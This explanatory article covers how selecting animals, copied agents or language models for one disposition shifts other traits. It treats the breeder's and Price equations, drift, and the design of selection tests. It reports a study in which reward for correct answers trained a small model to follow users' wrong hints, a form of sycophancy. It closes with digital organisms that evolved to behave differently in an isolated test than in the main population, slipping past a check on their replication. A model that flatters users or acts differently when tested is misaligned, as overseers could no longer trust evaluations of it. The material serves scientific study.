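# Correlated side effects when selecting agents for a behavioural disposition

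## What selection for a disposition is, and why other traits move with it

A behavioural disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as tolerating handling or sharing a resource. Selecting for a disposition means breeding or copying only the members of a population that show it. Biologists have selected foxes, rats and junglefowl for calmness around people, and engineers now do something similar with populations of learning programs and with language models.

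Selecting for one trait can change others because selection keeps whole individuals. A breeder who keeps the tamest tenth of her foxes also keeps their coats, hormones and appetites, and if the tame foxes differ from the rest in any of these, the next generation may well differ too. The same applies to keeping the most cooperative tenth of a group of agents. A side effect is any change that accompanies selection and was not its aim. A correlated response is a side effect that arises because the unselected trait is associated with the selected one. Side effects with other causes need other remedies, so it is useful to know which kind has occurred.

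### How selection works

Selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal copying. Suppose a breeder has a hundred caged foxes, some of which snap at a hand while others sniff it. She gives each fox the same test and lets only the ten calmest breed. Whether their pups are calmer than the last generation depends on inheritance. If the ten were calm only because a gentle keeper had raised them, their pups would start out no calmer than other foxes' pups. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from the additive effects of genes and so responds to selection.

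An engineer might start with a hundred agents, programs that act in a simulated world and learn from the results. The agents differ in the numerical weights of their neural networks. The engineer runs them through a task with a shared resource and overwrites the greediest with slightly altered copies of the most generous (population-based training works this way). A fox pup gets half its genes from each parent, in a new mixture, while a copied network keeps all of its parent's weights apart from the alterations. This far more faithful inheritance makes the engineer's selection faster but less precise, because it lacks the mixing that separates one gene's effects from another's.

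Training a single model fits the same pattern, though less obviously. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pairing of a prompt with a possible output as one member of a population. Reinforcement learning copies these members unequally by making high-scoring outputs more probable. The researchers built a toy case with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, which alone set its chance of reward, and a yes-or-no trait with no effect on reward. Over 2,000 training updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones, although the reward rule never changed. If no action had the trait to begin with, it could not spread. Association with quality is therefore enough to shift a trait, provided that actions vary in it. The experimenters put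 the association in by hand, so the toy case doesn't show how common such associations are in real models.

### Five routes to a change nobody selected

In *pleiotropy*, one gene affects several traits. A gene that dampens the stress response might make a fox calmer near people and also shift its breeding season. By analogy, one part of a language model's network might make the model both courteous and prone to agreeing with false statements.

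*Linkage* means that two traits have separate causes that are passed on together. Genes close to each other on a chromosome are usually inherited as a block, so a gene for calmness could bring along a neighbouring gene for bad teeth. Over many generations, the reshuffling of chromosomes tends to separate such genes. When an engineer copies a whole network, there is no reshuffling, so everything in it stays linked until further training or mutation alters the copies. Biologists call the spread of the useless neighbouring gene hitchhiking. They also use the word in a broader sense, more useful here, for the spread of any trait that does not itself contribute to success but is associated with something that does.

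*Drift* is change by chance. If three of a breeder's ten founding animals happen to have white feet, white feet may be common later for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Gleeson and Wilson (2023) report in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* that critics of the Russian farm fox experiment, the best known in the field, think its small group of founders made such an accident very likely.

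*Altered surroundings* can change a trait without selection. Regular meals make an animal heavier whatever its genes. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication, Volume II*, Darwin attributed the drooping ears of fancy rabbits partly to disuse of the ear muscles. Such effects occur in all captive animals, whether or not they have been selected. For this reason, the European scientific opinion *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) recommends excluding these effects from the definition of domestication.

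Finally, *the selection test may reward the trait directly*. When breeders test foxes by holding a hand in the cage, sluggish foxes score well along with fearless ones. Sluggishness would then spread even if sluggish foxes were no tamer than the rest.

Only pleiotropy and linkage produce correlated responses in the strict sense. Changes caused by drift or altered surroundings would happen even if the trait were unrelated to the disposition, and a test that rewards sluggishness selects for sluggishness rather than the disposition.

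### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. As Sober (2008) defines the terms in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection of a trait when individuals with it do better on average than individuals without it, and selection for the trait when having it causes them to do better. He illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles through a sieve with round holes. If all the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, only red marbles come out. There was selection of redness, but the sieve selected only for roundness.

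*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) uses the heart as its biological example. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. The two traits spread together, but only the pumping helped the animals survive. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits over the other when exactly the same organisms have both. Sober replies that "selection for" a trait is a causal claim like any other and that experiments can test it. An experimenter could silence the heart while it keeps pumping, then let it thump without pumping, and see how the animal fares in each case. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one gene, then its neighbour, then both.

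If two traits always occur together, someone running a selection programme can't tell which trait caused individuals to be selected just by looking at which ones were kept. To find out, they have to change one trait and leave the other alone.

It is easy to misjudge whether a trait causes fitness or only accompanies it. In 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some male long-tailed widowbirds, and those males had more success in mating. This suggests that the long tail itself helped males win mates, so there was selection for it. Soubki and colleagues cite this experiment, but they present the male's half-metre tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it.

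Their main experiment with a language model raises the same doubt. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included a hint from the user, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. A control run had no hints. They then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether a different wrong hint changed its answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

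Soubki and colleagues describe this as sycophancy that the reward did not target, and the reward did depend only on correctness. But a model that cannot do the sum and guesses among four options is right 25 per cent of the time, so it earns more reward by following hints that are right more often than that. The behaviour did change at a hint accuracy somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent. Following hints *caused* reward during training, which in Sober's terms is selection for hint-following. The toy case with the hidden quality is a better example of a trait that changed without being selected for.

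### Darwin's observation and the domestication syndrome

Breeders knew about side effects long before anyone knew about genes. Charles Darwin warned in *On the Origin of Species* that a breeder who keeps selecting any peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". He first called this "correlation of growth" and, from 1869, "correlated variation", as Darwin Online's comparison of editions shows. In one of his examples, fanciers selected carrier pigeons for long beaks, and the birds' tongues became longer too, though not in strict proportion. Darwin concluded that domestic varieties rarely or never differ in only one character. He admitted that the connection between the parts is hidden in most cases and certainly differs from case to case. He also saw that two parts may fit each other without a common cause, because selection improved first one and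 then the other.

Darwin's most famous example, the deafness of blue-eyed cats, held up less well. There was some truth in the rule, but it narrowed as people observed more cats. In 1859 he wrote that blue-eyed cats were "invariably" deaf. By 1861 he had changed this to "generally", and in 1866 he limited the rule to cats that were entirely white. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Correlation of growth* describes the exceptions he received by letter. An old friend, John Rodwell, owned a white, blue-eyed cat with good hearing, and found others when he asked his neighbours. In 1872 Darwin added a report that only males were affected, and then his cousin wrote to him about two deaf females.

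The modern counterpart of Darwin's list is the domestication syndrome. The claim is that domesticated animals of many species share a set of traits that nobody initially bred for, such as white patches, floppy ears and smaller brains.

Researchers disagree about which traits change together under domestication. Gleeson and Wilson accept that a domestication syndrome exists, but grant that no two domesticated species show exactly the same changes. Sánchez-Villagra, Geiger and Schneider (2016), in *The taming of the neural crest*, found the full set of traits only in dogs, though foxes came fairly close. Even in dogs, the traits do not always occur together. Staffordshire bull terriers have short muzzles, folded ears and often white fur, yet the canton of Zurich bans them as dangerous. However, a ban is weak evidence about temperament, and breeders may have selected for these looks later. Some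 critics doubt that the syndrome exists, but *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (2025) still describes it as a striking result of domestication.

Researchers also dispute the cause. One hypothesis is pleiotropy through the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that gives rise to pigment cells, much of the face and part of the adrenal glands. Selection for tameness would weaken these cells, and the other traits would follow. Gleeson and Wilson think no shared gene is needed. In their view, domestication changed mating, food, predators and the stress on mothers in similar ways everywhere, and these pressures produced similar traits. Because so much is unsettled, the list of traits is a poor basis for predicting what selection would change in a species that nobody has yet selected, let alone in a program.

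### Tameness, docility and cooperativeness

People often use these three words for one another, and a selection programme that does so may get a disposition it did not want.

Tameness is low fear and low aggression towards humans, as scored in a stated test. *Combined change of behavioral traits for domestication and gene‐networks in mice* divides tameness into active tameness, the motivation to approach people, and passive tameness, the reluctance to avoid them. The experimenters bred mice for approaching and touching a human hand, and five of the nine tameness-related traits they measured changed, including the two they selected for.

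Docility is readiness to accept handling, instruction or correction. Field biologists usually measure only the response to handling. For example, *Lovers, not fighters*, a study of Cape ground squirrels, scored how much males struggled when people trapped, bagged and released them. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1990) used the dictionary sense, "disposed to be taught", in *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*.

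Cooperativeness is a tendency to sacrifice some of one's own interests to benefit partners or the group. An agent can easily have one disposition and lack another. For example, a language model might accept every correction from its user but still take everything it can in a bargaining game against other models.

The best animal evidence comes from wolves and dogs. In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans*, Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2019) tested 15 wolves and 12 dogs, all raised by people, on a tray that slides forward only if the animal and a human pull both ends of a rope together. Wolves succeeded in 61.5 per cent of trials and dogs in 49 per cent, but species made little difference once the analysis allowed for practice and earlier success. Fourteen wolves and two dogs stole the human's end of the rope at least once. When there were two trays,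 wolves took the lead to the second one in 60 per cent of trials and dogs in 35 per cent. The wolves therefore worked with people about as well as the dogs did but deferred to them much less. However, because the task rewarded the animal with food, it measures skill at joint action and provides little evidence about willingness to make a sacrifice for someone else.

Tameness towards humans does not guarantee cooperation with one's own kind, as pet dogs show. Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Pet dogs prefer to work alone*, let 23 pairs of household dogs choose between an easy solo task and a harder joint one. The pairs coordinated on the joint task in only 5 per cent of trials, even when it offered a better reward. The low rate may partly reflect the task, because the joint apparatus was difficult and the dogs had little training on it. In an easier test at a fence,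 which the same paper reviews, pairs of dogs succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

Selecting for one disposition can also change another, and the side effect may be harmful, like the missing teeth that Darwin recorded in hairless dogs, neutral, like white feet on a calm fox, or useful. In Simon's model, which is an example of a useful side effect, docile people learn valuable skills from others, but because they cannot check everything they learn, they also pick up a habit of helping at a loss to themselves. Altruism then spreads as a by-product of docility as long as learners gain more from the skills than they lose by helping. Gintis (2004) reaches a similar result for people who internalise norms: altruistic norms spread along with norms that mostly benefit the person who holds them. Both results come from models, so they show only that such side effects are possible. Simon adds that the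 link would weaken if docile people could tell which lessons served them and which served only others, or could fake helping without detection, because they could then keep the skills and drop the altruism.

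## Estimating in advance what will come along

Breeders can predict roughly how large a side effect will be before they start selecting, if they know how strongly each trait is inherited and how closely the inherited parts vary together. The method comes from quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as weight or fearfulness that vary by degree and depend on many genes. Its predictions are fairly good for a few generations but poor over many. It also predicts only correlated responses, so breeders need a separate estimate of how much traits could change by chance in the same time.

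### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder scores her foxes for docility and keeps the most docile fifth. The average score of the foxes she keeps, minus the average of all her foxes, is the selection differential, S. Their pups will be more docile than the last generation, but by less than S, because they inherit only part of their parents' advantage. The fraction of S that reaches them is the heritability, written h². The change in the average from one generation to the next, R, is therefore

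R = h² × S

S depends on how selective the breeder is and how much her foxes differ. To separate the two, geneticists divide S by the trait's standard deviation, σ_P, and call the result the selection intensity, i. If the trait has a bell-shaped distribution, i depends only on the share of animals kept. It is 1.4 for the top 20 per cent and 2.06 for the top 5 per cent. If docility scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a heritability of 0.25, and the breeder keeps the top 20 per cent, the selected foxes score 1.4 above average and their pups 0.35 above average (1.4 × 0.25 × 1).

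*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on this equation, derives it from two main assumptions, that the offspring's average rises linearly with the parents' and that the population's average would not change without selection. The chapter also shows that a forecast can be wrong when parents have different numbers of offspring. In its example, five selected parents average 7 units above the population and the trait's heritability is 0.3, so the expected response is 2.1. But the highest-scoring parents have the fewest offspring, and weighting each parent by its number of offspring reduces the selection differential from 7 to 4.7 and the expected response to 1.41. Someone selecting for docility should therefore record how many pups each animal has as well as its score, in case the most docile animals breed poorly.

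### The correlated response

Now take a trait that the breeder ignores, such as the date on which her foxes shed their winter coats. The formula for its change per generation is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_PY

where X is the selected trait (docility), Y is the other trait (moult date), and

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of Y over one generation;
- i is the selection intensity on X;
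- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities;
- r_G is the genetic correlation between X and Y;
- σ_PY is the standard deviation of Y as measured in the animals.

Suppose moult date has a standard deviation of 10 days, a heritability of 0.36 and a genetic correlation of 0.4 with docility. Selection shifts the inherited part of docility by i × h_X = 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 of its standard deviation per generation. The inherited part of moult date therefore shifts by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of its own standard deviation. That standard deviation is h_Y × σ_PY = 0.6 × 10 = 6 days, so moult date shifts by 0.28 × 6 = 1.68 days per generation.

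In this example the side effect is smaller than the intended change, at 0.17 measured standard deviations against 0.35. But the unselected trait moves further, in standard deviations, whenever h_Y × r_G is larger than h_X. This can easily happen when selecting for behaviour, because a single behavioural test often has a low heritability while bodily traits often have high ones.

Predicting whether selection for docility will delay moulting in foxes requires the genetic correlation between the two traits, and checking whether docile foxes moult late is not enough. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives an example in which selection on one trait raises the selected parents' average by 10 units. Because the two traits go together in the same individuals, the parents also average 5 units above the mean in a second trait, which has a heritability of 0.3. Multiplying 0.3 by 5 suggests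 that the offspring will gain 1.5 units in the second trait, but they could show an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on whether the *inherited* parts of the traits go together. Traits can also go together because of the environment. Good food, for example, could make the same animals both large and early to breed without giving their young either trait.

A breeder can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook a side effect because the two traits appear unrelated. In the fox example, genes contribute only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the observed correlation between docility and moult date. If the non-inherited influences on the two traits had a correlation of −0.17, they would cancel this contribution. The breeder would see no association in her foxes, but selecting for docility would still shift the moult by 1.68 days a generation.

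When selection acts on several traits at once, applying the breeder's equation to each trait separately gives wrong answers. The general version is R = G P⁻¹ S, where R and S are now lists with one entry per trait, P is the table of measured variances and covariances, and G is the table of their inherited parts. Walsh gives the example of a crop in which the selected plants have 10 units less oil, 10 more protein and 100 more yield than average. Treating each trait separately predicts changes of −4.5 in oil, 2.7 in protein and 35.3 in yield. The general version predicts −13.6, 12.3 and 65.1 because it includes the correlations between the traits. Protein rises in this example even though selection acting directly on it is downward. A restricted selection index uses the same tables to keep a chosen trait from changing.

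### What chance would do in the same time

The moult could also shift through drift alone. If the breeder keeps an unselected line from the same stock, the two lines will diverge even when the traits are unrelated.

This drift is expected to produce a variance among lines of about 2F × V_A, leaving out a small term for the founders (Walsh 2015, *The Neutral Divergence of Quantitative Traits*). V_A is the additive genetic variance, the heritability times the square of the standard deviation (0.36 × 100 = 36 for moult date). F is the inbreeding coefficient, the share of the original genetic variance that each line is expected to lose by chance. With N effective breeders, F after t generations is 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t. The effective number is usually lower than the head count because some animals leave more young than others.

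With 50 effective breeders and ten generations, F is 0.096 and the variance among lines is 2 × 0.096 × 36 = 6.9. The difference between two lines has twice that variance, 13.8, so its standard deviation is about 3.7 days.

Over the same ten generations, a genetic correlation of 0.4 would shift the moult by 16.8 days, four and a half times the standard deviation from chance. A genetic correlation of 0.05 would shift it by only 2.1 days, and two lines would drift at least that far apart more often than not. With one selected line and one control, the breeder can't expect to detect a genetic correlation much below 0.18, where the shift is twice the standard deviation. To detect the 2.1-day shift as reliably, she would need about thirteen pairs of lines. Waiting longer helps only gradually, because the correlated response grows in proportion to time and drift grows roughly with its square root.

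These figures are optimistic. If the breeder measures only 50 foxes in each line, sampling error raises the 3.7 days to about 4.2. With ten effective breeders instead of 50, drift alone would give 7.6 days. The formula also assumes random mating. Xu points out in *The effect of selection intensity on genetic drift variance* that it is only approximate in selected populations, because selection changes both the genetic variance and the effective number of breeders. The most docile foxes will often be siblings, so keeping 50 of them may give far fewer than 50 effective breeders.

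Measuring drift directly requires many lines. Walsh calculates that it would take at least 200 to estimate the variance among them to within 10 per cent. Ten lines leave a range from about half the observed value to more than three times it. The theory has held up reasonably well, though, in studies that used many lines. In a flour beetle study published in 1984, Rich and colleagues kept twelve populations at each of four sizes for 20 generations and weighed the pupae. The lines diverged somewhat less than the formula predicts, but within the range expected by chance, except in some late generations of the smallest populations.

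Drift also makes the response in the selected trait vary between replicate lines. *Replicated selection for body weight in mice* describes six groups of lines from one stock, each with a line bred for large size, a line bred for small size and a control, with eight breeding pairs per line. The average responses over ten generations were very regular, but the heritability calculated from each line's response ranged from 25 to 46 per cent upwards and from 16 to 50 per cent downwards. A single pair of lines could therefore have given estimates almost anywhere in these ranges.

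### Estimates from three generations of junglefowl

To estimate a genetic correlation, geneticists compare one trait in an animal with the other trait in its relatives. If docile foxes tend to have late-moulting pups, and the families don't share some other influence, the inherited parts of the two traits are correlated. The covariance between one trait in a parent and the other in its offspring is half the genetic covariance, and for half-siblings it is a quarter. An *animal model* combines all the relatives in a pedigree in one calculation and adjusts for factors such as sex and year of birth.

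Agnvall, Jöngren and colleagues (2012), in *Heritability and Genetic Correlations of Fear-Related Behaviour in Red Junglefowl*, did this for the wild ancestor of the chicken. They crossed two captive populations to maximise genetic variation, producing 99 birds. At 12 weeks, each bird stood in an arena while a person approached in stages and finally touched it. An observer scored its behaviour every ten seconds from 20 (calm) to 100 (trying to escape, or frozen). The researchers bred the most fearful 27 per cent, the least fearful 27 per cent and the rest as separate groups, and continued this for two more generations. They also gave every bird a series of other tests. The table shows some of their estimates, with standard errors.

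| Trait | Heritability | Genetic correlation with fear of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of humans | 0.17 ± 0.09 | – |
| Relaxed behaviour after a model hawk passes | 0.14 ± 0.09 | −0.65 ± 0.34 |
| Switching between feeding places | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.60 ± 0.34 |
| Pecking for hidden food | 0.03 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.53 |
| Distance walked in an open arena at 4 weeks | 0.32 ± 0.11 | −0.18 ± 0.33 |
| Time to get up after being laid on its back | 0.08 ± 0.08 | −0.08 ± 0.50 |
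| Weight at hatching | 0.47 ± 0.08 | −0.09 ± 0.25 |

On these figures, breeding junglefowl for low fear should produce birds that are calmer after a hawk appears and search less for food. Domestic chickens do search less than junglefowl. If the breeder keeps the calmest 27 per cent (i = 1.22), the formula gives an increase of about 0.7 relaxed observations per generation, out of 30 in the test. Moving the genetic correlation by one standard error in either direction changes this increase to 0.3 or 1.1.

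The estimates are weaker than the paper suggests. It marks the three large correlations as significant at the 5 per cent level, but all three are less than two standard errors from zero, so they would pass only a one-sided test. The correlation of 0.95 involves a trait with almost no detectable heritability, and a genetic correlation means little when one trait hardly varies genetically. The correlations near zero are uncertain too. For the time to get up, a standard fear test in chickens, the standard error is 0.50, so a strong association in either direction is still possible.

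The birds' own scores also follow selection less consistently than the model's estimates. In the first generation, the fearful group averaged 81.4 and the calm group 50.4, a gap of 31 points. With a heritability of 0.17, the breeder's equation predicts a gap of 5.3 points in their offspring. The actual gap was 6.3, with a standard error of about 5.5. But one generation later, the line bred for low fear scored higher than the line bred for high fear, 57.7 against 54.2. Agnvall and colleagues report a clear response to selection, which they base on breeding values, the model's estimates of what each bird passes on. Those estimates draw on the pedigree and the model's fitted heritability, so they tend to move in the expected direction even when the scores don't.

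Differences between generations were much larger than those between lines. Relaxed behaviour after the hawk fell by more than half from the first generation to the second in the fearful, intermediate and calm lines alike. Selection in opposite directions can't easily explain a drop in all three lines. The researchers mention drift as a possible cause, but a change in the birds' surroundings or in how observers scored them would also fit.

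About a hundred birds per generation are therefore enough to suggest which traits a breeder should watch, but not to predict how much those traits will change.

### The Price equation

The breeder's equation requires heritabilities, which are estimated from data on relatives. The geneticist George Price found a more general relation that requires neither. In *Selection and Covariance* (1970), he presented it for gene frequencies but pointed out that it also applies to selection without genes. His example was a course that some students fail. If the chance of passing depends on IQ, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish.

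The derivation takes four steps and follows the form used in *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020). Each agent has a trait value z and a relative success w, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number per agent, so the average of w is 1. Δz is the difference between an agent's value and the average value of its copies, and E is an average over all the agents.

1. The old average is E(z).
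2. The new average is E(w(z + Δz)), because each agent counts in proportion to its copies.
3. The change is therefore E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
4. Since E(w) = 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of the covariance between w and z.

The result is

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is the part due to selection, and the last term is the part due to changes in transmission.

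Suppose four agents have relative success w of 0, 0, 2 and 2 and trait values z of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The old average trait value is 0.4. The average of w × z is (0 + 0 + 0.8 + 1.2)/4 = 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the copies are exact, the transmission term is zero and the average trait value rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Of the two agents with trait value 0.4, one left two copies and the other left none, so something besides the trait must have affected their success. The equation gives the same answer whether or not the trait had any influence.

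Now suppose that each copy loses 0.15 of the trait in further training. The transmission term is −0.15, and the average falls to 0.35 even though selection favoured the trait. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a case like this with 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners forgot the surprising parts and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became steadily simpler. An engineer who sees a trait decline in her agents therefore can't conclude that her test is selecting against it. She also has to compare parents with their copies.

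The derivation requires only two collections, a number for each member, and a record of which member of one came from which member of the other. It therefore applies to copied agents and to the possible outputs of a language model as well as to living things. An output whose probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent in a training step has a relative success of 1.5. A flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term for flattery is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change. Soubki and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with language models.

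The breeder's equation is a special case. The selection differential S is the covariance between relative success and the trait. The two successful agents average 0.5, which is 0.1 above the population average, so S is 0.1. Multiplying S by the heritability predicts how much of the change is passed on, and this step requires the assumptions about inheritance.

That step is simpler for exact copies. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* covers selection among clones, which pass on their whole genotype, so all genetic differences count, not only the additive ones. By the same reasoning, an agent's score differs from what it passes on only because of luck in the scoring. An engineer can therefore run each agent many times to average out the luck, then calculate the "genetic" correlation directly from the averages. If luck played no part in the fox example, the first round of copying would move the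 second trait by 1.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 5.6 units instead of 1.68.

The response to selection also ends sooner. If an engineer repeatedly keeps the best 20 of 100 agents and makes five exact copies of each, after three rounds every agent is a copy of the single best one. The whole population then shares that agent's incidental traits, until alterations to the copies reintroduce variation.

### From populations to a single network

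Most neural networks learn without any population. An algorithm adjusts the weights of one network in small steps. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends Price's split to this case and writes each step as

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ is the list of parameters, such as a network's weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M is a table that converts these slopes into changes in the parameters. The bias b covers influences such as momentum, which keeps the parameters moving in their earlier direction, and ξ is random noise.

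Frank starts with a population of different parameter lists. He rewrites the covariance in the Price equation as M times f, where M is the table of variances and covariances among the parameters and f holds the slopes from regressing success on those parameters. This has the same form as the breeder's equation for several traits, so selection on one parameter also shifts every other parameter that covaries with it. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the regression slopes become ordinary gradients, and another measure of the local geometry replaces the covariances. Plain gradient descent uses an M that is the same in all directions, while the Adam algorithm computes M from its previous steps.

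In plain gradient descent, M doesn't link one weight to another, so side effects arise only when behaviours depend on the same weights. A small enough step along the gradient of behaviour X changes behaviour Y by the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. This inner product plays the same role as genetic covariance in breeding. An engineer who can score both behaviours with a smooth function can calculate it before training starts, but it holds only near the current weights, so she has to recalculate it as they change.

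Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It shows where a link between two behaviours would enter the calculation, but an engineer still has to measure whether the link exists.

### How far ahead the formulas reach

All these estimates describe the population before selection, and selection changes it. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, writes that the starting variances usually predict the response well enough for a few generations but have essentially no predictive power in the long term. Genes that affect docility become universal or disappear, and the genetic correlation then depends on whichever genes still vary. If part of the original correlation came from linkage, recombination will also wear that part away.

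Careau et al. (2013) studied four lines of mice bred for wheel running, whose response to selection eventually stopped. The lines had less genetic variance than the controls, but the loss was too small to explain why the response stopped. Selection had also created a new association during the first ten generations. Genes that raised an animal's own running tended to occur with maternal effects that lowered running in the young. Measuring the founders could not have revealed this association because selection had not yet produced it.

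Extreme selection also takes a population outside the range anyone has measured. In the fox example, ten generations would raise average docility by 3.5 standard deviations, making the average fox more docile than all but about one in 4,000 of the founders. The breeder estimated her genetic correlation from ordinary foxes, and the straight-line relation between parents and offspring may not extend that far. Her ten-generation estimate of 16.8 days for the moult depends on both, so it is much less reliable than her first-generation estimate of 1.68 days.

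The Price equation is exact in every generation, but it doesn't forecast the next one. After the round of copying described above, the four agents have trait values of 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. If the two agents at 0.6 leave all the copies next time, the average rises to 0.6 and then stops, because no variation is left. If success has nothing to do with the trait, the average stays at 0.5, apart from chance fluctuations. Forecasting the change requires predicting which agents will succeed, which the equation takes as an input.

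*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) disputes the frequent criticism that this is a defect. It argues that running any calculation forward depends on added assumptions, and that the equation forecasts as well as standard population genetics when both start from the same ones. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* gives examples of sufficient assumptions. If the population contains only two types, the average determines the whole distribution. If the trait varies continuously, one can assume that its distribution stays bell-shaped, though a population descended from a few copied agents will rarely satisfy this.

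The easiest assumption to add is that the variances and covariances stay constant. *Treating symptomatic infections and the co-evolution of virulence and drug resistance* compares forecasts that assume this with a simulated epidemic of 20 competing strains. The forecasts had the right direction at first, but the covariances changed as some strains became common and others rare, and the forecasts for some traits became increasingly wrong. Anyone running a long selection programme should therefore remeasure the covariances every few generations, and much more often with copied agents, because their variation can run out in three generations.

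## Choosing the test and the unit of selection

A breeder selects foxes by their scores on a test, although the forecasts in the last section assume she can observe docility directly. Selection therefore favours anything that improves the score, whether or not it has much to do with docility. Before breeding begins, she has to choose the test and decide whether to compare individuals or whole groups, and each decision has its own side effects.

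### What the fear-of-human test measures

The junglefowl breeders selected on a fear-of-human test. Katajamaa and Jensen (2020), in *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross*, describe its later version. A 12-week-old bird stands alone in the dark in the middle of an arena 3 metres long and 1 metre wide. A person, who always wears the same clothes, stands still at one end. The test starts when the lights go on. After 60 seconds the person moves to the middle third of the arena, and after 120 seconds to the last third. At 180 seconds the person tries to touch the bird without chasing it. Every ten seconds, and again at the touch, the same person scores what the bird is doing:

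- 1 if it explores, stands or walks with a short neck;
- 2, 3 or 4 if it stands or walks with its neck stretched, flicking its head and calling (1–5 times in ten seconds scores 2, 6–15 times scores 3, and more than 15 scores 4);
- 5 if it calls loudly and tries to escape, or if it keeps completely still.

The bird's result is the average of these scores. Breeding for tameness means keeping the birds with the lowest averages.

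Birds could score low for quite different reasons. A calm bird has noticed the person and isn't alarmed, while a bold one is alarmed but goes on exploring. A slow bird may still have its neck down when a quicker one would have been calling for half a minute. Another bird may be used to people. Its chicks won't inherit that experience, though they may inherit a tendency to get used to things easily. A bird that is simply quiet may also score low, because most of the scale is based on counts of calls and head flicks. At the other end of the scale, fleeing and freezing both score 5, so a line bred for high fear may contain birds that react in opposite ways.

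The experimenters kept birds from all their lines in the same pens, so the lines had the same daily contact with people. Experience therefore can't easily explain a difference between the lines, but it can still affect which birds within a line get chosen.

The test picks up something stable. Agnvall and colleagues tested ten birds twice, five days apart, with two observers. The rank correlation was 0.89 between the two occasions and 0.83 between the observers. With only ten birds, the true figure for the two occasions could well be as low as 0.6. A high correlation also doesn't show that the test measures fear of humans, since a bird that is generally quiet would score similarly on both days.

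These numbers also suggest that repeating the test would gain little. If two scores of the same animal have a correlation of t, averaging n scores changes the heritability from h² to

n × h² / (1 + (n − 1) × t)

With a heritability of 0.17 and a repeatability (t) of 0.89, averaging two tests raises the heritability only to 0.18, and averaging more can't raise it above 0.19. (If t were 0.3, five tests would raise it to 0.39.) Most of the stable differences between junglefowl scores therefore seem to come from something other than the additive effects of genes, perhaps early experience, and repeating the test can't average those differences out.

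Testing the selected animals in a different way can show how narrow the selected trait is. Agnvall and Jensen (2016), in *Effects of Divergent Selection for Fear of Humans on Behaviour*, found that five generations of selection had markedly changed the birds' reaction to people but had not affected their foraging or how long they took to get up after being laid on their backs. The selected trait would be more accurately called "low fear of this person in this arena" than "low fear".

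O'Sullivan, a specialist quoted in WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments*, points out that hens can react strongly to strangers and still have perfect feathers, because they normally never meet a stranger. Commercial poultry breeders therefore score several traits. They also place daughters of the same father on different farms and in different kinds of housing, because families differ in how much their behaviour changes with the environment.

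### Organisms that behaved differently in the test

A test setting can differ from normal life in ways the experimenter no longer notices. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a case from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computing time. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy faster.

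He therefore paused the system at every mutation, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. If it was faster than its parent, he deleted it. Otherwise he returned it to the population. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then started to rise.

The test environment gave the same inputs every time. Some mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, but in the main population they copied themselves faster than their ancestors. This could happen without anything like an intention to deceive, because Ofria deleted the fast mutants that copied themselves quickly in the test and left the ones that didn't.

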